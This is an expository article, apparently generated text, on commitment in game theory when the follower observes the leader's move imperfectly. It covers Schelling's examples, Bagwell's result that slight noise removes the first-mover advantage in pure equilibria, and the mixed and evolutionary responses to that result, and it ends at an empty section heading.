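# Commitment and cooperation when commitments are observed imperfectly

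## Commitment, observation and the kinds of noise

In game theory, a commitment is a choice, or a rule for choosing, that its maker cannot revise once the other side responds. People, firms and states make commitments to change that response. A firm may build a large plant so that a rival will build a small one, or a government may threaten retaliation so that a neighbour will not invade. A commitment cannot influence someone who does not know about it. People rarely see a commitment exactly as it is, though the classical theory mostly assumes that they do. Since the mid-1990s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked out what happens when the other side sees the commitment with error, only sometimes, only in part, or only after spending resources to look.

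Heinrich von Stackelberg showed in 1934 that committing first can be an advantage when two firms choose how much to produce. The economist Thomas Schelling then extended the idea well beyond markets. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit him with two conditions for a useful commitment: it must be irreversible, and its maker must communicate it reliably to the rival.

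A house sale shows both conditions at work. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. Simply announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. At a price of $18,000 he would now lose $3,000 on the deal, where before he would have gained $2,000. Any price above $16,000 leaves him worse off than walking away, and a seller who understands this can take $16,000 or keep the house. (The forfeit has to be big enough. With a bet of $3,000 the buyer would still pay up to $17,000.)

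Irreversibility fails if the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer, a weakness that Schelling pointed out. Communication fails if the seller never hears of the bet. The seller then holds out for $19,000, which the buyer cannot afford to accept, and both lose a sale they would have liked, so an unseen commitment leaves the buyer worse off than no commitment.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) described committing as reducing some of one's own payoffs "visibly and irreversibly". He added that visibility takes more than words. A person can post a signed cheque but cannot prove over the telephone that the signature on a cheque is real. Some institutions exist to make such proof impossible. Under a compulsory secret ballot, a voter cannot prove how he voted, so nobody can profitably buy his vote or threaten him for it.

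The standard example of a commitment that meets the first condition but fails the second comes from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy all life on the surface of the earth if anyone attacks the country, and no human being can switch it off. An American general who doesn't know about the machine sends his bombers to attack. Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), a handout for a course on strategy, explains that the automatic trigger makes the machine credible but that keeping it secret is the crucial flaw. The Soviets should have announced it at once and invited American officials to inspect it. Lindley (2009), in *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, draws the same lesson for deterrence in general, since deterrence requires fear and people can't fear a threat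 they haven't heard about.

### Best replies, equilibria and the first mover

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) introduces newcomers to the terms needed to put a value on a commitment. A game consists of the players, the strategies open to each, and the numerical payoff each player receives from every combination of strategies. A best reply is the strategy that earns a player the most given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best reply, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibria matter because if all the players believed any other prediction, at least one of them would want to do something other than what it predicted.

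One of Myerson's games has both pure and mixed equilibria. Two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive; when they differ, the friendly one gets 0 and the aggressive one 40. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both pure equilibria, meaning that each player simply picks an action. In a mixed equilibrium, players randomise, and here each is friendly with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, a player gets an average of 2/3 × 50, or 33.3, by being friendly and 2/3 × 40 + 1/3 × 20, also 33.3, by being aggressive. Each player's probabilities therefore leave the *other* player indifferent between the two actions, which looks odd at first sight. Much of the later dispute about noisy commitment is about whether to take equilibria of this kind seriously.

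In a leader-follower game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, observes something about that commitment before acting. For a laboratory experiment, Huck and Müller built a small game of this type, modelled on two firms that choose quantities. S is the quantity a firm produces when one firm leads and the other follows, and C is the quantity it produces when both choose at once. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

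| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is also C, so the leader earns 3.20. This is the simultaneous-move outcome. If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, he answers S with S and C with C, so the leader picks S and earns 4.80, which is 50% more. This is the Stackelberg outcome.

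This gain depends entirely on the follower seeing the leader's action. Apart from its effect on the follower, S is the worse action, and both players know that a leader who could switch from S to C unnoticed would earn 6.40.

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, such as patrolling a site on 60% of days, chosen at random. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that, except in knife-edge cases, such a leader in a two-player game does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

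### Moving first, and promising to reciprocate

Gaining an advantage over a rival is one use of commitment. The other is to make cooperation possible, and the game for studying it is the prisoner's dilemma, whose discovery the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher. In 1950, at the RAND Corporation, they had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs used from here on are these:

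| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, and −1 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Each player defects whatever he expects the other to do, so both get 0 when they could have had 2. Taking turns exploiting each other would average only 1 a round, which is less than they would get from mutual cooperation.

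Moving first does not help a player here. If the leader visibly commits to cooperating, the follower gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so he defects and the leader gets −1. A player needs to commit instead to a rule for responding to the other's move. Schelling distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a course of reaction. A promise to return cooperation also fixes a reaction. Suppose Column moves first and Row has committed to copying Column's move. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates and both gain. Schelling observed that if the two must move at the same time, one promise is not enough and both players must make one.

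Without the binding commitment, the arrangement fails, because Row would rather take 3 than 2 once Column has cooperated, and Column can work this out beforehand. Myerson treats this as the general problem with promises and threats. They are meant to influence the other player, so carrying them out no longer serves that purpose once he has acted.

Conditional cooperation also requires more observation than the quantity game, where the follower only has to see the leader's choice. Column has to see that Row's rule exists and is binding, and Row has to see what Column did. When both act at once, each has to see the other's rule, and computer scientists have implemented this with programs that read each other's code before acting. Schelling noted a similar problem in disarmament talks, where nobody can enforce a promise to comply if breaches are undetectable, even when punishment is guaranteed.

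### Five ways to see a commitment badly

The simplest kind of noise is a signal that is sometimes wrong. Huck and Müller produced one with an urn of 100 numbered chips. After the leader had chosen S or C, someone drew a chip. In one version of the experiment, the follower's envelope carried the wrong letter if the chip was numbered 91 to 100. The follower therefore always received a signal, which had a 90% chance of being correct.

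Another of Schelling's cases is bargaining by letter. Each side is bound by its final offer once it signs, but the other side learns of the offer only when the letter arrives, and may by then have signed an incompatible offer of its own. In this case the follower sees the commitment only with some probability. A letter that arrives proves the commitment, provided nobody could have forged it, but until one arrives the follower cannot tell whether a letter is in the post or was never written.

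A follower may also observe a commitment accurately but incompletely. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), the leader's possible actions fall into groups, and the follower learns only the group. For example, a rival might know only that a plant's capacity is between 50,000 and 100,000 tonnes. When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the follower can't observe its probabilities directly. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019), the follower estimates them from a limited number of observed plays. These estimates can be rough. If a guard patrols each day with 60% probability, someone watching for ten days will see patrols on five or fewer of them more than a third of the time.

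In other cases the follower can learn the truth, but doing so takes money or effort. The seller of the house could perhaps confirm that the buyer's bet is real by paying a lawyer $500 to examine the contract, and American officials could have sent a delegation to inspect the doomsday machine. Before making the main decision, the follower must then decide whether to look.

Finally, the leader may mean what it announces and the follower may know precisely what that is, but something else may still happen. The Princeton handout raises the concern that a doomsday machine might go off by mistake or in response to a very small attack. Perfect knowledge of the machine's design would not remove that risk, because the fault lies in the execution.

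### False alarms and missed breaches

Many of these cases fit a two-by-two table. The leader either made and kept a commitment or did not, and the follower receives a signal of either "kept" or "not kept".

| | Signal "kept" | Signal "not kept" |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment made and kept | 1 − f | f |
| Commitment missing or broken | m | 1 − m |

The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that a commitment that was made and kept looks missing or broken. The missed breach rate, m, is the probability that a missing or broken commitment looks sound. In Huck and Müller's urn, f = m = 0.1. For the unforgeable letter, m = 0 and f is the chance that it arrives too late. For the secret doomsday machine, f = 1 and m = 0, because Washington sees nothing whether the machine exists or not. The Princeton handout also includes a country that announces a machine but builds only a convincing shell. If the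 sham is perfect, f = 0 and m = 1. In the last two cases f + m = 1, so the signal "kept" is equally likely whether or not the commitment was made and kept, and it carries no information. Noise has full support when f and m both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Either signal can then occur whatever the leader did, so neither proves what he did.

Suppose Row is again visibly bound to copy Column in the prisoner's dilemma, but now copies the move the signal shows. If Column cooperates, he gets 2 with probability 1 − f and −1 with probability f, an expected payoff of 2 − 3f. If he defects, he gets 3 with probability m and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 3m. He therefore keeps cooperating as long as f + m is below 2/3. When both rates are 0.1, noise reduces his expected payoff from cooperating from 2 to 1.7, which is still more than the 0.3 he would expect from defecting.

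That calculation depends on Row being bound to act on the signal whatever he privately believes. A follower who is not bound will weigh the signal against what he expected. Say he is 99% sure that the leader kept the commitment, and the signal, wrong one time in ten, comes up "not kept". The probability that the leader kept it is still 0.99 × 0.1 divided by (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9), or about 92%, so a sensible follower carries on as before. But a leader who expects this has less reason to keep the commitment. Kyle Bagwell started from this point to reach his 1995 result that, in pure strategies, the slightest noise can remove the first mover's advantage. An error rate that barely reduces the value of a promise to reciprocate can therefore eliminate the advantage of moving first. The problem for the theory is to determine when a little noise only slightly reduces the value of commitment and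 when it removes that value entirely.

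## How slight noise removes the first mover's advantage

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees that move exactly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption and weakened the second very slightly. Huck and Müller modelled their quantity game on his example, which has the same structure but simpler payoffs. The leader's payoff again comes first.

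| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

As in that game, both players choose C when they move simultaneously, and here each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice exactly, the follower matches it, so the leader plays S and gets 5.

Moving first raises the leader's payoff by 1 and lowers the follower's by 2, so the follower is worse off for being able to see the leader's move. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain that the follower loses because the leader knows he has this information, not because the information itself harms him.

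### The proof with a 1% error

Now suppose the follower receives a signal, s or c, that matches the leader's action, S or C, with probability 0.99. Both players know this probability. In a pure equilibrium the leader plays either S or C for certain, so there are only two cases to check.

Suppose first that there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S. The follower's strategy is a best reply to S, which means that he acts as someone who is certain of S. Usually he sees s and plays S. Occasionally he sees c, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the leader nevertheless played S as

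(1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 0 × 0.99) = 1.

If the follower expects S but sees the signal c, he blames the signal on error and still plays S, which gives him 2 instead of 1. He therefore plays S after either signal. The leader can then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5, because the follower ignores the signal c that the switch will almost certainly produce. So the leader does not stay with S, and this is not an equilibrium.

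Suppose instead that the leader plays C. The follower is certain of this, attributes any s signal to error, and plays C after either signal. Both players get 4, and either would get 3 by switching to S alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is the only pure-strategy equilibrium, and its outcome is the same as if the follower had seen no signal.

The proof requires only that the error rate be above zero, so it would work for an error rate of one in a billion just as it does for 1%.

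The follower ignores the signal because he thinks he already knows what the leader did, even though he knows the signal is right 99 times in 100. *Signaling Games with Costly Monitoring* (2023) says that he stops trusting any signal he gets, which is a natural but slightly misleading summary of the argument.

### The general theorem and its premises

Bagwell's theorem covers any two-player game of this kind with finitely many actions and signals. If every signal can occur after every action, and the follower has exactly one best reply to each action, then the noisy game and the simultaneous game have the same pure equilibrium outcomes.

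The proof generalises easily. If the leader plays a single action in equilibrium, the follower is certain of it whatever signal he sees, so he always makes the same reply. The leader must then be playing a best reply to that fixed reply, just as in the simultaneous game. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the simultaneous game remains an equilibrium when the follower ignores his signal, because neither player has a reason to change.

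Several premises hold this up, and small changes to Bagwell's game show what each contributes.

The follower is certain of the leader's action because the argument allows only pure strategies. If the leader randomises, the follower knows the probabilities but not which action came up, so the signal becomes useful again. Bagwell's example has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader almost always plays S.

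The theorem also fails if the follower lacks a unique best reply. Suppose he got 2 instead of 1 from answering S with C. If he is certain that the leader played S, he is now indifferent between his two actions, so he loses nothing by playing S after s and C after c. The leader then expects 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, so she plays S. The follower has no reason to change, and this pure equilibrium preserves nearly all of the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller state the uniqueness condition only in a footnote.

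When payoffs are common knowledge, the follower can work out what the leader will do. Suppose instead that 5% of leaders have costs so high that they always play C, and that the follower cannot tell which kind he faces. If all the other leaders play S, he starts out 95% sure that the leader has played S. A c signal lowers that probability to about 16%, so he responds with C. An ordinary leader again expects 4.98 from S and 4.02 from C, and therefore plays S. Nobody randomises in this equilibrium, and the follower is uncertain only because leaders differ. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) examines this possibility.

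With full-support noise, the follower can always attribute an unwelcome signal to error. If errors occurred only after C, S would always produce the signal s, so a c signal would prove that the leader had played C. The follower would then respond with C, which would give the leader good reason to stay with S.

The leader can still lose the first mover's advantage when the signal can sometimes prove a deviation. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, discuss Maggi's version of the problem, in which two firms can choose any quantity in a range and the signal always falls within a band around the leader's true quantity. A signal outside the band around the quantity the follower expects would prove that the leader had deviated. Even so, in every pure equilibrium the leader produces the simultaneous-move quantity.

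This happens because a leader in this model can cheat by a tiny amount. Moving slightly towards the simultaneous-move quantity shifts the band of signals slightly, and the only signals that could reveal the move lie at the band's edge, where they hardly ever occur. As the move gets smaller, the gain from cheating shrinks in proportion, but the expected penalty shrinks much faster. In Bagwell's two-action game, the leader cannot make such a small move.

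The remaining premise is that the follower starts from the equilibrium prediction and uses the signal only to revise it. This premise is standard in game theory, but it is the one people outside the field are most likely to find strange.

### Why the advantage vanishes all at once

It seems odd that a signal that is right 99.9999% of the time is worth no more to the leader than no signal. In *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Turocy (2016) computed the equilibria of Bagwell's game at different levels of accuracy and remarked that the payoffs change continuously with the signal's accuracy.

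The jump comes from a tie. The follower has four pure strategies: always play S, always play C, play the action the signal indicates, or play the opposite. With an error rate of *e*, the payoffs are as follows.

| Follower's strategy | Leader plays S | Leader plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Always S | 5, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Obey the signal | 5 − 2*e*, 2 − *e* | 4 + 2*e*, 4 − *e* |
| Always C | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Do the opposite | 3 + 2*e*, 1 + *e* | 6 − 2*e*, 3 + *e* |

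When the leader plays S and there is no noise, "obey the signal" and "always S" both give the follower 2, because the two strategies differ only after a c signal, which never arrives. Obeying is therefore a best reply, and the leader's advantage depends on the follower obeying. With any noise, obeying gives him only 2 − *e*, while "always S" still gives him 2. This loss can be arbitrarily small, but an equilibrium requires an exact best reply, so the follower can't obey the signal in an equilibrium where the leader plays S.

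Better accuracy makes *e* smaller but doesn't restore the tie. At an error rate of 1%, the follower gains a hundredth of a unit by ignoring the signal, and the leader then gains a whole unit by switching to C. At one in a million, the follower gains only a millionth of a unit, but the leader still gains a whole unit. If people overlook differences that small, the theorem is not a convincing forecast of their behaviour at that error rate.

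Noise also removes the usual reason for rejecting one equilibrium. Huck and Müller point out that their game has two pure equilibria even without noise. In one of them, the leader plays C because the follower would answer even S with C. Without noise, theorists normally reject this equilibrium because a follower who had seen S would hurt himself by playing C. They require an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that players would still choose best replies after moves that nobody expected.

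With noise, even when the leader plays S, the follower sees only a signal that could have come from C, so if he is sure the leader chose C, he can sensibly stick with C. Sequential equilibrium, the usual extension of subgame perfection to imperfect information, restricts what players believe after events that should never happen in equilibrium. Greinecker and colleagues note that it rules out no equilibria in Bagwell's game, because every signal can occur whichever action the leader chooses.

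Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer describe the same thing in terms of the value of information. They imagine that a random draw decides whether the follower receives the signal, and that the leader never learns the result. The value of the signal is the difference between what an informed and an uninformed follower earn in the same equilibrium. They prove that this value is zero in a pure equilibrium with known payoffs, however accurate the signal is, because the follower already knows what the leader has done with or without it.

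Even an exact signal has no value by this measure. But if the leader deviated from the action the follower expected, an exact signal would force the follower to abandon that expectation, and this is enough to deter the leader from deviating. When the noise has full support, every signal can occur after the expected action, so no signal forces the follower to abandon his expectation.

### A follower who takes the signal at face value

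If Bagwell's follower instead always acted on the signal, playing S after s and C after c, then at an error rate of 1% the leader would expect 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 3 = 4.98 from S and 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 6 = 4.02 from C. The leader would therefore play S and keep 98% of the first mover's advantage.

The two error rates can also differ. If S produces a false c with probability *f*, and C produces a false s with probability *m*, then against a follower who takes the signal at face value, the leader gets 5 − 2*f* from S and 4 + 2*m* from C. S is better as long as *f* + *m* is below 1/2. With equal error rates, S keeps its advantage until the signal is wrong a quarter of the time. The advantage shrinks gradually as errors become more frequent, as one would expect.

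The face-value follower can be as rational as Bagwell's follower. Whether ignoring the signal is the better choice depends on how sure the follower was of the leader's move beforehand. If, after seeing the signal, he thinks the leader played S with probability *p*, then S gives him 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) and C gives him *p* + 4(1 − *p*), so he should play S whenever *p* is above 1/2. By Bayes' rule, with an error rate of 1%, he should ignore a c signal only if he was more than 99% sure of S beforehand, and ignore an s signal only if he was more than 99% sure of C. For any starting belief in between, his best reply is to follow the signal.

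The two followers differ only at the extremes, where the follower is already certain of the leader's move, and in a pure equilibrium Bagwell's follower is certain by definition. Suppose ten inspectors, each with an independent 1% chance of error, all report that the leader played C. If the leader really played S, the chance of this is one in a hundred billion billion. A follower who was certain of S beforehand still plays S, while one who began with a one-in-a-million doubt would have changed his mind after the fourth report.

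Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to applying the theorem to real cases because the argument works only if people treat equilibrium beliefs as observed facts. Hardly anyone is that sure of what a rival has done without looking, since the rival may be irrational, have unusual preferences, or expect something different.

The objection is strong, but a slight doubt is enough to make the follower act on the signal only when the signal is more accurate than the follower's own forecast. The follower described earlier was 99% sure and had a signal that was wrong one time in ten, so it was sensible to ignore the signal. Accuracy therefore matters again once there is some doubt that the leader cannot remove, and the theorem holds regardless of accuracy only for followers who have no doubt.

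*Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, by Kim, proposes changing how players draw inferences from signals instead. In one example, a worker's output equals his effort with probability 0.9999 and otherwise falls one unit short. If output is one unit below the equilibrium effort, standard theory requires the employer to believe that the worker made that effort and was unlucky. Kim finds it more reasonable to suspect that the worker made less effort, and proposes that players keep their equilibrium expectation only if the signal was reasonably likely under it.

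With a cut-off of 5% and an error rate of 1%, Bagwell's follower may believe a c signal, so there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S. Both playing C is also still an equilibrium, because Kim's rule permits any belief after an unlikely signal, including the belief that an s signal was a mistake. The proposal therefore makes the first mover's advantage possible again but doesn't guarantee it. It also requires a follower who is supposedly certain of the leader's move to depart from Bayes' rule, although he would behave the same way under Bayes' rule if he had slightly more than 1% doubt.

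### What the theorem rules out

Bagwell states in his abstract that even slight noise eliminates the first-mover advantage, but his theorem covers only pure equilibria. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. At 99% accuracy, Turocy finds three equilibria: the pure one, a mixed one in which the leader rarely plays S, and a mixed one in which the leader nearly always plays S. Huck and Müller's subjects also moved towards the Stackelberg outcome as they gained experience.

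The theorem shows that, when the noise has full support and the follower has no doubts, three things cannot all be true: the leader reliably plays S, the follower reliably responds to what he sees, and both do the best they can.

Noise threatens an outcome the leader wants only if the leader would like to take the commitment back once the follower's reply is settled. In Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players, a player who secretly turned aggressive against a friendly opponent would get 40 instead of 50. A leader who commits to friendliness therefore has no reason to cheat, and mutual friendliness remains a pure equilibrium however poor the signal is. But mutual aggression is also an equilibrium under noise, and the leader can't rule it out by being visibly friendly, as it could with exact observation.

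Promises to reciprocate are more vulnerable to noise. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma Row can commit either to copying Column's move or to always defecting, and that Column misreads Row's choice 1% of the time. Column would cooperate with a copier, as before, and defect against a defector. If Column is certain that Row will copy, he cooperates whatever signal he sees, so Row can switch to defecting and get 3 instead of 2. In the only pure equilibrium, Row commits to defecting and Column defects, so both get 0.

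A 1% error rate in observing Row's rule removes cooperation from all the pure equilibria. In the case considered earlier, Row was visibly bound to his rule but occasionally misread Column's move, and a 10% error rate lowered Column's payoff by only 0.3.

If Column takes the signal at face value, Row expects 1.98 from copying and 0.03 from defecting, so he copies, and Column also gets 1.98. In Bagwell's quantity game, a follower who reasons from equilibrium earns 4, while one who takes the signal at face value earns 1.99, so reasoning from equilibrium benefits the follower and hurts the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning deprives both players of nearly everything they could have gained.

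## The mixed equilibrium that keeps most of the advantage

Bagwell's proof covers only pure equilibria. According to Huck and Müller, Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens complained that game theorists had never justified that restriction. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens describe a mixed equilibrium in which the leader keeps most of its advantage when the noise is small.

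Suppose the signal is wrong with probability *e* and the leader plays S with probability *x*. The follower is indifferent between his two replies when he thinks S and C are equally likely, so the leader has to play C just often enough to make them equally likely after a c signal. A c signal comes from a misreported S with probability *xe* and from a correctly reported C with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *e*). These probabilities are equal when *x* = 1 − *e*, so the leader plays C with probability *e*. With a 1% error rate, she plays C 1% of the time. After an s signal the follower is then 99.99% sure that she played S, so he plays S.

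The follower's reply to c must in turn leave the leader indifferent, or she would not randomise. If he plays S after c with probability *q*, her expected payoffs are

S: 5 − 2*e*(1 − *q*)

C: 4 + 2*e* + 2*q*(1 − *e*)

Setting them equal gives *q* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*). The leader's payoff is then 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), and the follower's is 2 + *e*.

| Error rate | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after c | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
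|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.875 | 2.10 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 | 2.25 |

The leader gets 5 with exact observation and 4 in the pure equilibrium, so at 1% error the mixed equilibrium lets her keep 99% of what she gains by moving first. She does slightly better than she would against a follower who always trusts the signal, which would give her 4.98 at 1% error and 4.80 at 10%. The equilibrium follower sometimes ignores a c signal, so false c signals hurt her less often.

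The equilibrium disappears when the error rate passes 25%. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1 whatever the follower does, and an S reply raises it by 2, so she will play S only if doing so raises the chance of an S reply by at least one half. When the signal is wrong 25% of the time, a follower who always matches it replies with S 75% of the time if she plays S and 25% of the time if she plays C, a difference of exactly one half. At error rates between 25% and 75%, no way of responding to the signal produces a large enough difference. Turocy found that the equilibrium returns once the error rate reaches 75%, because a signal that is usually wrong is informative to a follower who treats s as evidence of C and c as evidence of S.

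A third equilibrium is close to simultaneous play. The leader plays S only with probability *e*. The follower plays C after seeing c, and plays S with probability 1/(2 − 4*e*) after seeing s. At 1% error, that probability is 51%, and the leader gets 4.01 and the follower 3.97. As the noise grows, the leader's payoffs in this equilibrium and the near-Stackelberg one converge, reaching 4.5 at an error rate of 25%. At that rate, she still plays S 25% of the time in this equilibrium and 75% in the near-Stackelberg one.

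### The same construction for a promise

The pure equilibrium did more harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where Row commits either to copying Column's move or to defecting. Suppose Column misreads Row's choice with probability *e*. By cooperating instead of defecting, Column gains 2 if Row copies and loses 1 if Row defects, so he is willing to cooperate if he thinks the chance that Row copies is at least 1/3.

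Here too a mixed equilibrium recovers most of the loss. Row copies with probability (1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*). Column always cooperates when Row looks like a copier, and cooperates with probability (2 − 5*e*)/(3 − 5*e*) when Row looks like a defector. At 1% error, Row copies 98% of the time and gets 1.99, while Column gets 1.94. Each would get 2 with exact observation and 0 in the pure equilibrium. At 10% error, Row gets 1.92 and Column 1.45. Column bears most of the remaining loss because he sometimes cooperates with a defector. The equilibrium exists up to an error rate of 40%.

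In the quantity game, the follower prefers the pure equilibrium, which gives him a payoff of 4 instead of about 2, but in the prisoner's dilemma both players prefer the mixed equilibrium.

### Beyond two players

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allowed any number of leaders and followers. They found that some pure subgame perfect equilibria of the exact-observation game may not survive slight noise. In generic games, however, the slightly noisy game always has equilibria close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the exact-observation game. A generic game has no coincidental ties between payoffs, so tiny random changes to the payoffs would not affect anything important.

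The result guarantees only that at least one subgame perfect outcome survives. A game with several leaders can have several such outcomes, and the one that survives need not be the one a particular leader hoped for. Güth and his co-authors say that their result also depends crucially on the condition on payoffs.

The mixed equilibrium can also fail when someone else can change the follower's payoffs. Suppose the follower has to buy what he needs to carry out his reply, from one seller if he plays S and from another if he plays C. If he is exactly indifferent after a c signal, either seller can be sure of the sale by cutting the price by a cent. As long as the sale is profitable, one of them will do so, and the follower won't stay indifferent.

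### Which equilibrium to expect

With small noise, Bagwell's game has three equilibria. One of them keeps the leader's advantage, but that doesn't mean anyone will play it. Van Damme and Hurkens tried to solve this problem with a theory of equilibrium selection, a procedure that picks one equilibrium out of several by comparing their properties. Their theory combines elements of one by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten with elements of a later one by Harsanyi alone, and it selects the near-Stackelberg equilibrium.

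The obvious rival is the pure equilibrium, which is attractive because it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing strategy alone. In a mixed equilibrium nobody would lose by changing, because players randomise only when they are indifferent between their options. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) therefore set selection theory aside and asked where players would end up if they learned from experience or imitated one another. Their version of the game has simpler payoffs but the same three equilibria.

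The first models have very large populations of leaders and followers who gradually shift towards strategies with higher payoffs. Without noise, these processes favour the Stackelberg outcome. With any noise, populations that start close enough to the simultaneous-play outcome converge to it. The range of starting points from which this happens does not shrink to nothing as the noise vanishes.

Behavior near the Stackelberg outcome depends on details of the process. When nearly all leaders play S, followers who ignore the signal do slightly better than those who obey it, so more followers ignore it. Once enough do, leaders gain by playing C. As more leaders play C, obeying the signal becomes worthwhile again, and leaders then return to S. Under the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, the populations circle the mixed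 equilibrium without settling. Under a common variant that divides those growth rates by the average payoff, they settle.

Oechssler and Schlag also studied finite populations in which individuals occasionally pick a strategy at random. If these random choices are very rare and the population is larger than 1/*e*, where *e* is the error rate, the populations spend almost all their time at the outcome of simultaneous play in the long run. The population must therefore exceed 100 individuals at a 1% error rate, or 10 at a 10% error rate.

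The threshold arises because followers should heed an s signal only if real S choices are more common than errors. Suppose everyone is playing C and one leader tries S. In a population of 50, that leader makes up 2% of leaders, which is more than a 1% error rate, so followers do better to heed the signal and other leaders can then profit from S. In a population of 500, the same leader makes up only 0.2%, so followers do better to ignore the signal.

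Only one of the processes Oechssler and Schlag study always leads to the Stackelberg outcome, with or without noise. In it, an infinite population adjusts continuously, and everyone who changes strategy switches to an exact best reply to the whole population's current behavior. They consider this somewhat unrealistic because it requires people to know so much. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler 2000), concludes that almost all the processes allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage, and that many select only that outcome.

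This is a serious objection to treating the near-Stackelberg equilibrium as the obvious prediction, but a weaker argument for Bagwell's pure equilibrium. A process that allows one outcome may allow others, depending on where people start, and the finite-population result concerns a long run that may be very long. The case for the pure equilibrium also depends on its being strict, yet the follower has little to lose by deviating, since at 1% error he loses only a hundredth of a unit by obeying the signal instead of ignoring it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pure equilibrium isn't strict. If Column always defects, Row gets 0 whether he copies or defects, so the stability result for the quantity game doesn't automatically apply to promises.

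### Can a follower stay exactly indifferent?

The mixed equilibrium is also awkward, because after a c signal the follower has no reason to play S 49% of the time instead of never or always. The equilibrium requires that rate only because it makes the leader indifferent between S and C. If he played S after a c signal slightly more often, she would always play C, and if slightly less often, she would always play S.

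In the mixed equilibrium at 1% error, the leader still plays C exactly 1% of the time if her payoff from C rises by half a unit whatever the follower does, because that frequency depends only on the follower's payoffs and the noise. The follower changes instead, ignoring 23% of c signals rather than 49%. This is hard to believe as a description of how people respond to temptation, since one would expect the leader to play C more often.

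One defence of the mixed equilibrium is that no individual has to randomise. In a large population of followers, about half might always ignore a c signal while the rest always act on it, and a leader who meets one at random faces the same odds as before. But this doesn't explain why the followers would divide in the right proportions. Oechssler and Schlag's populations cycle forever, which shows that learning need not produce those proportions.

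Assuming that leaders make mistakes better defends the conclusion, though not the exact equilibrium. Oechssler and Schlag cite work by Adolph from 1996 in which commitment recovers its value once players also err in carrying out their choices. Suppose the leader plays the other action by mistake 2% of the time, and the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If a follower expects S and sees c, Bayes' rule makes a mistake by the leader about twice as likely as a false signal, so he plays C. For the same reason, a follower who expects C and sees s plays S. Since he follows the signal whichever action he expects, the leader aims for S and gets about 4.96. This is the only pure equilibrium, and neither player is indifferent in it.

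The leader's slips have the same effect that deliberate randomising had before. Real departures from S need only be more common than false reports of them, which is plausible when the signal is very accurate and much less so when it is poor. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds a similar result in games where followers must pay to see the leader's move. Commitment is worthless there when players are fully rational but regains its value when they are only approximately rational.

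### Noisy leaders in the laboratory

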